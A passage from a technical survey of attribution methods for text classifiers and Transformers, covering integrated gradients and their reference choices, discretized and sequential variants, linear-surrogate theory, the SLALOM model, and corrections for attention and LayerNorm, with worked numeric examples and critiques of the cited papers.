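Each εₛ is a fresh sample of normally distributed noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient of an image classifier can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to people, and they argue that a local average is more meaningful than the value at one point. The method addresses this fluctuation rather than saturation. They recommend noise of 10–20% of the input's range and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They tested the method only on images and judged the results by eye.

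Adding local noise to an input does not move it to the steep part of a saturated curve. In the counting example with three positive words, 20% noise raises the expected score only from 0.00037 to about 0.0006.

Averaging gradients over noisy inputs may also fail to remove some of the noise in text gradients. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) represented each film review with 32,000 numbers (64 for each of 500 words) and found that about 6,000 directions accounted for nearly all the variation between reviews. Training does little to shape the gradient in the remaining directions, so according to their theory it stays close to the network's random starting values and can be large. A word's gradient norm may then mostly reflect those starting values. Averaging wouldn't remove a component that is the same for every noisy input.

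Melamed and Caruana instead train several networks from different random starting points. They discard words with very large gradient norms and keep those whose gradients point in similar directions across the networks. In a negative review of a Steven Seagal film, the words with the highest norms were neutral, while their method picked out words from "poor story" and "impossible plot". This single example, chosen for illustration, is weak evidence that the method works in general, but it is a plausible reason not to trust the gradient norm.

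### The reference input for a text

For images, a common reference is a black image. Text has no obvious equivalent, and the choice of reference can change the sign of a word's score even in an additive model. Suppose each word's embedding is a single number, 3 for "superb" and 1 for "decent", and the logit is their sum. Integrated gradients gives the words scores of 3 and 1 if the reference for each word is 0, but 1 and −1 if it is 2. Both results are correct, because "decent" adds more to the logit than a reference of 0 and less than a reference of 2.

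*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a reference with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself, and suggests the zero vector for text. This advice fits a logit better than a two-class probability. In the counting example, a neutral text has a logit of 0 but a probability of 0.5. A two-class model gives a probability near zero only to a text it confidently assigns to the other class, so such a text does not represent an absence of information.

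Researchers still use several references. For classifiers built on RoBERTa, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists the zero vector, the average of all embeddings, the padding token (which fills out short texts) and the mask token. BERT and related models learn during pretraining to predict words replaced by the mask token, so this token is their closest equivalent to a missing word.

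Most large language models are trained to predict the next token and have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models therefore lack a suitable reference, because they aren't trained to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. The model in that paper is trained with masks and uses them as its reference. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token as the reference for generative models and describes it as neutral. That seems doubtful, since in ordinary training the token marks the end of a text, not a missing word in the middle.

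*FRInGe* (2026) warns that different references can produce qualitatively different explanations. One response it describes, Expected Gradients, averages integrated gradients over many references, typically real examples from the data. For an additive logit, each word's score shows how much more that word contributes than the average reference word in its place.

*XU-RS* (2026) applies this to a language model that answers medical questions, using other questions from the training data as references. It explains a measure of the model's uncertainty instead of a class score. The references consist of real words, but the method compares the two prompts position by position. It pairs the seventh token of one question with the seventh token of another, so halfway along the path the model receives the average of two unrelated words.

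### Paths that match no words

Even with a good reference, the points between it and the text are generally not the embeddings of any words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points are unreliable because the network never trained on them. Their method replaces the straight line with a path that passes close to real words. Starting from the actual word, it looks among the nearest words in the embedding space for the next stop. It then adjusts that word's embedding so that every component lies between those of the original word and the reference, and repeats the process. The score adds up each gradient times the step to the next point:

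Σₖ ∇ᵢF(xᵏ) · (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

Sanyal and Ren tested it on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained on three sets of film reviews. With padding as the reference, it beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine cases on a measure of how much the prediction changes when the top-scoring words are blanked out. People also preferred its heatmaps, though that shows only that the highlighted words looked sensible to them.

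Staying close to real words may not explain the improvement. Across the nine cases, the average correlation between closeness and performance was only 0.32, and for RoBERTa on IMDB reviews it was −0.68. With DistilBERT on IMDB, picking intermediate words at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about 90% of the improvement.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) repeated the comparison with the mask token as the reference. The table gives comprehensiveness for short film-review sentences from SST-2. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-scoring 20% of words, and higher is better.

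| Method and reference | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized, padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Sequential, padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients, mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized, mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential, mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

On this measure, the discretized method beat ordinary integrated gradients in all nine cases when the reference was padding and lost in all nine when it was the mask. Changing the reference improved ordinary integrated gradients more than bending the path had. Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) propose another path that stays close to real words, and report better results than existing methods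 on almost all their measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

Enguehard's own method avoids a different problem. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the words at once, so the intermediate points can resemble sentences with another meaning or none. Sequential integrated gradients leaves the rest of the text alone and moves only word i, from the mask embedding m to its real embedding:

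SIGᵢ = (xᵢ − m) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢF(x with word i at m + α(xᵢ − m)) dα

It then rescales all the scores in the text by a common factor. By completeness, the score before rescaling is

SIGᵢ = F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

This is leave-one-out with a mask in place of deletion, so two runs of the model give the same number exactly, without gradients. For a 25-word sentence, the method needs 1,250 gradient computations at 50 steps per word to approximate the results of 26 ordinary runs. Enguehard reports that explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days with BERT on one graphics processor.

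The equivalence also means that the saturation problem returns. In the counting example with three positive words, each word's score on the probability is 0.0023 before rescaling, compared with 0.167 for ordinary integrated gradients. Rescaling makes the scores larger but can't restore information about the effect of removing several words. For f = min(k, 1) with two positive words, both scores are 0, so there is nothing to rescale. The good results in the table are unsurprising, since the test removes words and the method measures the effect of masking them.

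### Linear models fitted to different neighbourhoods

All these methods summarise a curved function with one number per input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods do this by fitting a linear surrogate model to the classifier. The methods differ in the altered inputs on which they fit the surrogate (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the error.

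| Method | Altered inputs |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus normally distributed noise |
| Gradient × input | The input multiplied by a number just below 1 |
| Integrated gradients (zero reference) | The input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out (by zeroing) | The input with one feature set to zero |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | The input with random sets of features set to zero |

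KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, and the eighth method is a version of LIME that uses normally distributed noise. The gradient methods fit the linear model whose gradient is closest to the classifier's. For SmoothGrad, the weights w minimise the average of ‖∇f(x + ε) − w‖². The average gradient minimises this quantity, so w is the same as SmoothGrad's formula. For integrated gradients, the same argument gives the average gradient along the line, multiplied by the input.

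Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues had already proved part of this in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the same weights as an ordinary linear regression fitted to the classifier's outputs for the noisy inputs.

The framework explains the numbers in the counting example. For the probability, the gradient gives 0.00037 because it fits a line to the flat end of the curve. Integrated gradients gives 0.167 because it fits a line to the whole curve from zero to three positive words. For the logit, both methods give 3 because the function is a straight line, so the best fit is the same in every neighbourhood.

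Han and colleagues advise choosing attribution methods that return a linear classifier's weights. Gradients and SmoothGrad do this, while gradient × input and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by its input. The advice fails for a classifier that adds up word embeddings, because it applies the same weights to every word, so the weights alone can't distinguish one word from another. They acknowledge that none of the eight methods suits discrete inputs in general.

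They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. The theorem states that any linear explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has an error that reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood.

In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the line from the original input to the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least d, because d is the lowest maximum error that any linear model achieves.

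In the counting example, for texts with k = 0 to 3 positive words, the best linear model of the probability with a constant term is 0.643 + 0.167k. It is off by at most 0.143, so d = 0.143. The tangent line at k = 3 is off by almost 0.5 at k = 0. The theorem guarantees that both lines are off by at least 0.143 somewhere, but it doesn't follow from the theorem that the tangent line's largest error is more than three times that of the best line.

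The theorem shows that a linear explanation can't be accurate everywhere if the classifier isn't linear, which is nearly true by definition. It doesn't show that each method must be less accurate than another in some neighbourhood that matters to users, because the worst input could be a set of embeddings that corresponds to no text. When d = 0, as it is for the logit here, the theorem places no limit on any method.

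An experiment in the same paper gives better support for choosing a method according to its use. Using a neural network trained on life-expectancy data, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method rated least important. When they set these features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient × input, leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP identified unimportant features best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The data were tabular, but the nearest equivalent for text is deleting words, which is much more like setting features to zero than adding noise.

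## Transformers trained on data where word effects add up

A linear surrogate fits a classifier perfectly when the classifier adds up one number per word. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue that Transformers can't do this, even when they are trained on data in which word effects add up exactly. If that is right, word scores for BERT or GPT-2 can't match these models exactly, even on texts without words like "not" or "extremely" that change the effect of other words.

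### Repeating a word

The argument depends on how a Transformer combines words. An attention head gives each word j a vector vⱼ and an attention weight aⱼ, and outputs the weighted average

Σ aⱼvⱼ, with Σ aⱼ = 1

The attention weights sum to 1 because they come from a softmax. Suppose a text is k copies of "perfect". All the copies have the same vector v and the same weight 1/k, so the head outputs k · (1/k) · v = v. The later layers therefore receive the same input for one "perfect" as for ten, and the logit stays the same. In an additive model with constant b and weight w for "perfect", the logit would be b + kw, which changes by w with each copy.

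The theorem also covers additive models whose weights depend on a word's position. Such a Transformer can represent an additive model only if the model is constant or depends only on the first word. Adding heads or layers doesn't help, because each one again averages identical vectors.

The proof only works if the texts differ in length. If every text has n words, the network can attend equally to all of them and multiply the average by n, which gives the exact sum. When lengths vary, the network can't do this because it doesn't have the length of each text.

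The proof also leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each word's position in a Transformer. Without them, a BERT-style model gives the same output for any order of the words, except that which word comes first can matter if the classifier reads its answer from the first position. The model in the proof is therefore almost completely insensitive to word order, but it still isn't additive.

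### Positions and the CLS token

BERT and GPT-2 have positional embeddings, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. BERT also puts a special CLS token at the start of every text and makes its prediction from that token's output, whereas the proof treats CLS as an ordinary word. If CLS and k copies of "perfect" get equal attention, CLS receives 1/(k + 1) of it, and later layers could compute k from that fraction. *Contextual Counting* (2024) analyses a trained Transformer that has no position information but counts using a similar token at the start.

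Leemann and colleagues reply that practical models would still behave as the theorem predicts. To recover a sum from an average, the layers after the attention step would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. A network of BERT's size could not store that many cases.

This overestimates the difficulty. The later layers need only the text's average word weight and its length, whose product is the sum, so they don't have to recognise the text itself. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study a similar step, in which a layer turns a fraction such as 1/k back into the count k. They prove that the layer's width must grow in proportion to the text's length, which is far slower than exponential growth. BERT's layers have 3,072 hidden units, and the texts in Leemann and colleagues'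 experiment have at most 30 words. Yehudai and colleagues also prove that, for texts of a given length, one layer can count a word exactly if the embeddings have at least as many components as the vocabulary has words.

But a network capable of counting may not learn to count. Yehudai and colleagues trained small Transformers to count in texts of 50 tokens, and the error rose sharply as soon as the test texts were longer. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Gemini 1.5 to count the ones in long sequences, and its most common answer by far was 100.

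The theorem may apply more directly to some newer models than Leemann and colleagues claim. Barbero and colleagues analyse Transformers in which position affects only the attention weights, a design they believe many current language models use. In these models, the copies of "perfect" still have identical vectors, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The repeated-word argument therefore applies here too, as long as no special token or instruction precedes the text.

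### An experiment with ten words

Leemann and colleagues tested their claim on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They gave ten words fixed weights:

| Words | Weight |
|---|---|
| "the", "we", "movie", "watch" | 0 |
| "good", "best", "perfect" | 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 |
| "ok", "bad", "worst" | −0.6, −1.0, −1.5 |

A program generated random texts with an average of 15 words and a maximum of 30. Each text's true logit was the sum of its words' weights, and the program picked the label at random with the corresponding probability. The researchers trained BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and some fully connected networks (which have no attention) on these texts. They then tested the models on texts consisting only of the word "perfect", written once, twice, three times and so on. Each added "perfect" raises the true logit by 1.5. The fully connected networks followed the rise with some error,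 but the outputs of all three Transformers hardly changed, however many layers they had.

The rounded outputs of a four-layer BERT show the same behaviour with two words:

| Text | True logit | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| "perfect" | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| "perfect perfect" | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| "worst" | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| "worst worst" | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| "worst perfect" | 0 | 0.0 |

No additive model can match these BERT outputs. Adding a second "perfect" after the first doesn't change the output, so an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of 0 in second position. It would then output −2.6 for "worst perfect", the same as for "worst" alone, but BERT outputs 0.

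These models had positional embeddings, and BERT had its CLS token, so the result doesn't depend on the theorem's simplifications. But the test texts were very unlike the training texts. With this distribution of lengths, fewer than one in two million training texts has only one or two words. A text that repeats "perfect" ten times has a true logit of 15, more than six standard deviations from the average.

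Most of the training texts also had between 12 and 18 words, so a model could fit the data well without accounting for length. A model that always multiplied the average word weight by 15 would have a mean squared error of only about 0.2 on the true logits, whose variance is about 5.6. It would also give the same output, 22.5, for any number of "perfect"s. BERT's output was different, so it didn't learn exactly this rule. The experiment shows what Transformers tend to learn from such data, and the results for fully connected networks show that the architecture makes a difference. The experiment doesn't show that Transformers couldn't learn the sum from texts of more varied length.

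Leemann and colleagues also computed Shapley values for the repeated "perfect". In the data, each copy contributes 1.5. The scores for a fully connected network were close to that, but those for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. This pattern would arise if a model gave an empty text a logit of 0 and one or more copies a logit of 2.5, because each of k copies would then score 2.5/k. So the scores may describe the Transformer correctly but still mislead a researcher who uses them to learn about the data.

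### Two numbers per word

As an alternative to additive surrogates, Leemann and colleagues propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each word a value v and an importance s, and its output is a weighted average of the values:

F = Σ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A word's value is the logit of a text containing only that word. Its importance determines how much it counts when other words are present. In one real film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could override it.

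If a classifier behaves exactly like this, a researcher can find all its parameters from very short texts. The output for a one-word text is that word's value. The output for a two-word text then gives the share of attention that one of its words receives. For the BERT above, the values of "perfect" and "worst" are 2.5 and −2.6, and the output for the pair is 0. The share of "perfect" is (0 + 2.6)/(2.5 + 2.6) = 0.51, and the difference in importance is ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. With equal importances, SLALOM predicts −0.05 for the pair, which is close to BERT's output. For a vocabulary of V words, the procedure runs the classifier 2V − 1 times.

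The exact procedure is numerically unstable, so the researchers fit SLALOM to many outputs at once. Their fast version uses random pairs of words from the text, and a more accurate version uses copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted. With 5,000 samples, the fast version took about 2 seconds per text, compared with 11.6 seconds for SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and 0.01 seconds for a gradient. *The Language of Trauma* (2024) fits a single SLALOM to 100,000 two-token samples and uses it for a whole collection of texts about traumatic events. Scores fitted to two-token samples describe how the classifier treats words in pairs, which may differ from how it treats the same words in a full sentence.

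SLALOM ignores word order entirely, and words interact in it only by diluting one another's effects. Its output is a weighted average of the words' values, so it can't be lower than the lowest value or higher than the highest. SLALOM therefore can't reproduce the toy classifier for "not good", which gives the pair a lower output than either word alone. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

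### Values of 2, 1 and 0

Averaging can make a word's leave-one-out score differ from its value. Suppose "great", "nice" and "film" have values of 2, 1 and 0 and equal importance. The output for "great nice film" is their mean, 1. Deleting "great" lowers it to 0.5, deleting "nice" leaves it at 1, and deleting "film" raises it to 1.5. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0.5, 0 and −0.5. "Film" affects the output despite its value of zero because it takes a third of the attention from the other two words. "Nice" has a positive value but scores 0 because its value equals the average. The deep averaging network has the same property when its last layers are linear.

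A gradient can approximate these deletions if each word has a dial λᵢ that is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent:

F(λ) = Σ λᵢ exp(sᵢ)vᵢ / Σ λᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Write N for the numerator and R for the denominator. By the quotient rule, the derivative at the full text is

∂F/∂λᵢ = exp(sᵢ)vᵢ/R − exp(sᵢ)N/R² = αᵢ(vᵢ − F)

A word thus raises the output only if its value is higher than the output for the whole text. The derivative with respect to the importance sᵢ is the same expression, so that expression also appears in gradients through attention.

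The main text of Leemann and colleagues' paper instead gives a derivative proportional to vᵢ · exp(sᵢ), which they call the linearised SLALOM score. Their appendix reaches αᵢ(vᵢ − F), then drops F because it is "independent of i". That justifies dropping R, which divides every score by the same amount. But F is multiplied by αᵢ, which differs between words, so dropping it is valid only when F = 0.

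| Score | "great" | "nice" | "film" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vᵢ · exp(sᵢ), divided by R | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Derivative, αᵢ(vᵢ − F) | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The mistake changes the size and sign of the scores, but it can change their ranking only when the importances are unequal. For example, in a text containing only "great" and "nice", with exp(s) equal to 1 and 3 respectively, the output is (2 + 3)/4 = 1.25. The linearised scores are 2 and 3, so "nice" ranks first. But the derivatives are 0.19 and −0.19, and deleting "nice" would raise the output to 2.

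Divided by R, the linearised score is αᵢvᵢ, the word's share of the weighted average, and the shares sum to the output. It measures how much the output would change if the word kept its attention weight but its value became zero. Users who want the effect of deleting the word need the derivative or, better, leave-one-out.

### How well the surrogates fit

Leemann and colleagues fitted three surrogates to the outputs of Transformers trained on the ten-word data. One had a single weight per word, another had a separate weight for each word at each of 30 positions, and the third was SLALOM. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

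| Transformer | One weight per word | Weights by position | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1 layer | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT, 1 layer | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT, 12 layers | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

SLALOM fits best in every row, though only by a small margin for GPT-2. The position-based model can reproduce the simpler one by using the same weight at every position, so it should fit at least as well. Its larger errors must come from the fitting procedure, a penalised regression with 300 weights, and are not evidence of what additive models can represent.

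The simple additive model's errors are also small. If the Transformers' outputs vary about as much as the true logits, the additive model accounts for roughly 91% to 96% of their variation, and SLALOM for 95% to 99%. The Transformers were therefore close to additive on texts like those in the training data, even though they failed completely on repeated "perfect"s.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Transformers on data generated by a SLALOM and then recovered its parameters almost exactly. They present this as evidence that SLALOM suits Transformers in a way that additive models don't. But some of the difference in results could come from the data, because these Transformers were trained on 400,000 samples with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 30 words, while the additive experiment used 25,000 samples of mostly similar length.

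Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in output. The accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the best competitor, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network layer by layer. LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation had similar errors, and the researchers suggest that this may be the lowest error linear surrogates can reach. That seems premature, because they fitted SLALOM to small deletions from the same text, which is almost the same task as the test, and relevance propagation isn't fitted to deletions at all. Fitting a linear model to the same small deletions would show how much of the gain comes from SLALOM's form. In the paper's separate deletion benchmark, which checks only the ranking of words, SLALOM did no better than SHAP on average.

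SLALOM's two scores for each word, value and importance, seem to capture different things. On film reviews, the values had a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.69 with the weights of a Naïve Bayes model, compared with 0.29 to 0.37 for the importances, so the values are fairly similar to what a plain bag of words would learn. For a BERT classifier, words like "somehow", "probably" and "however" had strongly negative values and high importance. Four small edits to a review, including adding such words, changed the classifier's label from positive to negative without essentially changing what the review said. This test is useful evidence because it checks the scores against the classifier's own behaviour.

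### Additive near one text

Leemann and colleagues' theorem rules out a single set of weights that works for all texts. They conclude from it that common attribution methods can't describe Transformers accurately, but this doesn't follow, because those methods compute new scores for every text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that most such methods are designed only to satisfy completeness, which concerns the scores for one text and one baseline.

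SLALOM itself can be nearly additive around a text. Suppose someone deletes several words that together hold a share A of the attention. The exact drop in output is

Σ αᵢ(vᵢ − F) / (1 − A)

where the sum runs over the deleted words. The derivatives alone predict the same expression without the division by 1 − A. In a 200-word review with equal importances, ten words hold 5% of the attention, so the derivatives predict 95% of the true change. In "great nice film", deleting the last two words removes two-thirds of the attention, and the derivatives predict only a third of the change. An additive explanation can therefore be accurate for small deletions from long texts, and poor for short texts or for texts in which a few words hold most of the attention.

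Experience with language models suggests the same. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), surrogates that predict the effects of removing parts of the input work well in many settings. Their main drawback is the computation needed to fit a new one for each example, so the paper's method trains a single surrogate that calculates the scores for any example from the model's attention weights.

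How words are removed also matters. Masking, unlike deletion, keeps the text the same length. If the mask token has a value of 0 and the same importance as every other word, the denominator of SLALOM's average stays constant, and SLALOM becomes exactly additive. Kang and colleagues used masking in their tests of DistilBERT, so the variation that additive surrogates didn't explain must come from unequal importances or from interactions between words that an average doesn't capture, rather than from changes in length.

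## Attention and normalisation layers that distort gradient scores

SLALOM treats a Transformer as a single weighted average, but a real Transformer also multiplies vectors together and rescales them many times before it computes a logit. These steps change what gradient × input scores add up to, and a theorem by Euler gives the size of the change.

### What the scores add up to

Suppose that multiplying all the inputs of a function by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ:

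f(cx) = cᵏ f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c to 1 gives

Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k f(x)

If multiplying a network's inputs by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^k, its gradient × input scores add up to k times the output. A network of ReLU layers without constant terms has k = 1, because multiplying its inputs by c multiplies its output by c, so its scores add up to the logit.

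The theorem also applies to each term of a formula, which explains two sums from earlier sections. In the study-room recogniser, 3·book has k = 1 and 2·desk·lamp·book has k = 3, so the scores sum to 3 + 3·2 = 9 when all three words are present. For "not good", where f = g − 2ng, the scores sum to 1 + 2·(−2) = −3.

Attention contains similar products. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors called values, and it computes the weights from two other vectors per word, a query and a key. An attention score is the dot product of one word's query and another word's key, divided by a constant, and the softmax turns these scores into the weights. The query and the key both grow in proportion to the embeddings, so an attention score has k = 2.

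Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate this with single numbers. An input of 3 gives a query of 3·4 = 12 and a key of 3·5 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to 0 lowers the product by 180, but gradient × input gives a score of 3·(4·15 + 12·5) = 360.

In this example, the query and the key come from the same input, so the score of 360 overstates the effect of removing even that one input. If they came from two different words, each word would correctly score 180, because zeroing either word removes the whole product. Only the sum of the two scores would be too large.

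### Normalisation layers

Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which keep the vectors at a similar size. LayerNorm, the version in BERT, subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Doubling x leaves y almost unchanged, so k is close to 0 and the scores at the layer's input sum to almost 0.

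Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified LayerNorm and attention heads as the main reasons why gradient × input gives unreliable explanations of Transformers. Their standard was conservation, the requirement that scores add up to the output, which they checked one layer at a time. For LayerNorm they proved that

total at input = ε / (variance + ε) · total at output

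With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the total is left.

In a small example, the embeddings are (3, 0) for "superb" and (0, 4) for "film". The classifier adds them, divides the sum by its length and uses the first component as the logit. (This omits mean subtraction.) The sum is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the logit is 0.6.

| Score | "superb" | "film" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
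| Gradient × input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, length held constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The gradient × input scores sum to zero, although the logit is 0.6. The negative score for "film" is still correct, because the word lengthens the vector without adding to its first component and so lowers the logit. But a reader who expected the scores to add up to the logit would conclude that the two words together contributed nothing.

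For an attention head, Ali and colleagues found an extra term:

total at inputs = total at outputs + 2 Σ Cov(s, x) · ∂f/∂y

Here s stands for the attention scores, x for the vectors the head averages and y for its outputs. The attention-weighted covariance is large when the words with high attention scores also have distinctive vectors, which is likely because the scores are computed from the same vectors. The factor of 2 is the k of the attention score. The paper assumes that s and x average to zero, but the formula holds without this because both terms it combines equal the covariance.

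### Holding attention and normalisers constant

To correct this distortion, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants when computing the gradient, which leaves the prediction unchanged. In that computation, each attention head becomes a fixed weighted sum and each LayerNorm a fixed linear function, both with k = 1. This takes a few calls to a standard stop-gradient function and makes the calculation slightly faster.

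The result is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. In that method, each unit divides its share of the output, its relevance R, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢWᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖWₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting input i to unit j. In a ReLU network without constant terms, this gives the same scores as gradient × input. For Transformers, researchers have to choose rules for attention and normalisation. Ali and colleagues' rules give the same scores as gradient × input with those parts held constant.

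Two tests evaluated the scores on film reviews. The first started with a text made entirely of placeholder tokens and restored the words from the highest score to the lowest, measuring the probability of the correct class along the way. The second replaced words with placeholders, starting with those whose scores were closest to zero, and measured the squared change in the logits.

| Method | SST-2, restoring (higher is better) | IMDB, restoring | SST-2, replacing (lower is better) | IMDB, replacing |
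|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Constant attention | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Constant normalisers | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from holding the normalisers constant. Holding only attention constant made the scores slightly worse in the restoring test on IMDB, and on SST-2 it added only 0.001 once the normalisers were constant. It helped more in the replacing test. Ordinary gradient × input was already far better than a random order, so its ranking was still useful even though its scores don't add up to the output.

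### What the constants leave out

Holding the attention weights constant excludes the effects of a word's query and key from its score. This remedy therefore misses any influence a word has by drawing attention towards or away from other words.

There is a similar loss in the normalisation example, where holding the length constant gives "film" a score of 0, although deleting it would raise the logit from 0.6 to 1. The same happens to the word with a value of 0 in the averaging example from the previous section. The remedy makes the scores add up by leaving out how words dilute one another.

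Ali and colleagues used their method to look for bias in a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Among names, "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed predictions most strongly towards positive, and "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among those that pushed most strongly towards negative. They argue that their method is less prone to confounding than a simple correlation between names and predictions, because it separates a word's contribution from those of the other words in the sentence.

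That claim comes close to the bag-of-words assumption. The score of "castro" depends on attention weights and normalisers computed from the whole sentence. Holding them constant during the gradient calculation doesn't remove that dependence, so the same name can score differently in another review. The scores can help identify names to investigate, but swapping names in the same sentences would test for bias more directly.

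### Attention self-repair

Edin and colleagues object that treating attention as constant discards potentially crucial information. They also found that ordinary gradients lose some of the same information, for a different reason. Their paper is mainly about finding which internal parts of a language model produce a behaviour, but they also apply the method to words.

Write sⱼ for an attention score, αⱼ for the resulting weight and gⱼ for the derivative of the logit with respect to that weight. Raising sⱼ increases αⱼ at a rate of αⱼ(1 − αⱼ), and it lowers every other weight αₖ at a rate of αⱼαₖ. By the chain rule,

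∂f/∂sⱼ = αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)gⱼ − Σ αⱼαₖgₖ

where the sum runs over all the other words k. The weights sum to 1, so 1 − αⱼ is the sum of the other weights, and the expression becomes

∂f/∂sⱼ = αⱼ Σ αₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

This is close to zero when all the words that receive much attention have similar values of g, because shifting attention from one to another changes very little.

In an example from Edin and colleagues, three words have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Suppressing the attention score of either of the first two words shifts its weight to the other, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Suppressing both scores shifts the weight to the third word and lowers the output to 0. The gradient with respect to each score is 0, although the first two scores together determine the output.

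A word also affects the output through its value, and that part of the gradient doesn't vanish. In the example, gradient × input through the values gives the words scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to the output. Self-repair therefore hides a word's influence on where attention goes, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the word's total score to zero.

The researchers looked for self-repair in real language models, among the attention patterns that contained the most important 1% of weights. They counted a case when at least two words had weights above 0.01 and the values of g varied by less than 10% of their mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In the cases they examined, suppressing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone. This confirms that the mechanism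 operates in real models, but they had selected cases in which the formula predicts it, and the counts don't show what share of the attention patterns is affected.

### Three changes to the gradient

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the gradient calculation and leaves the prediction alone.

To counter self-repair, GIM divides all the attention scores by 2, recomputes the softmax, and uses the resulting, more even weights in the gradient. If the weights in the example were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the formula would give a gradient of 0.005 for each of the first two scores. With the more even weights, 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, it gives 0.031. The gradient is larger because the third word, whose value differs from the others, gets more weight. If all the words had the same value, the gradient would still be 0, which is correct because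 moving attention between them would not change the output.

GIM also holds the divisor in normalisation layers constant, as Ali and colleagues do. It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the input: queries and keys, attention weights and values, and two parts of the feed-forward layers. Halving turns the 360 in the earlier example into the correct 180. For the product in "not good", halving gives −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", which match their Shapley values but no longer equal the effect of deleting one word.

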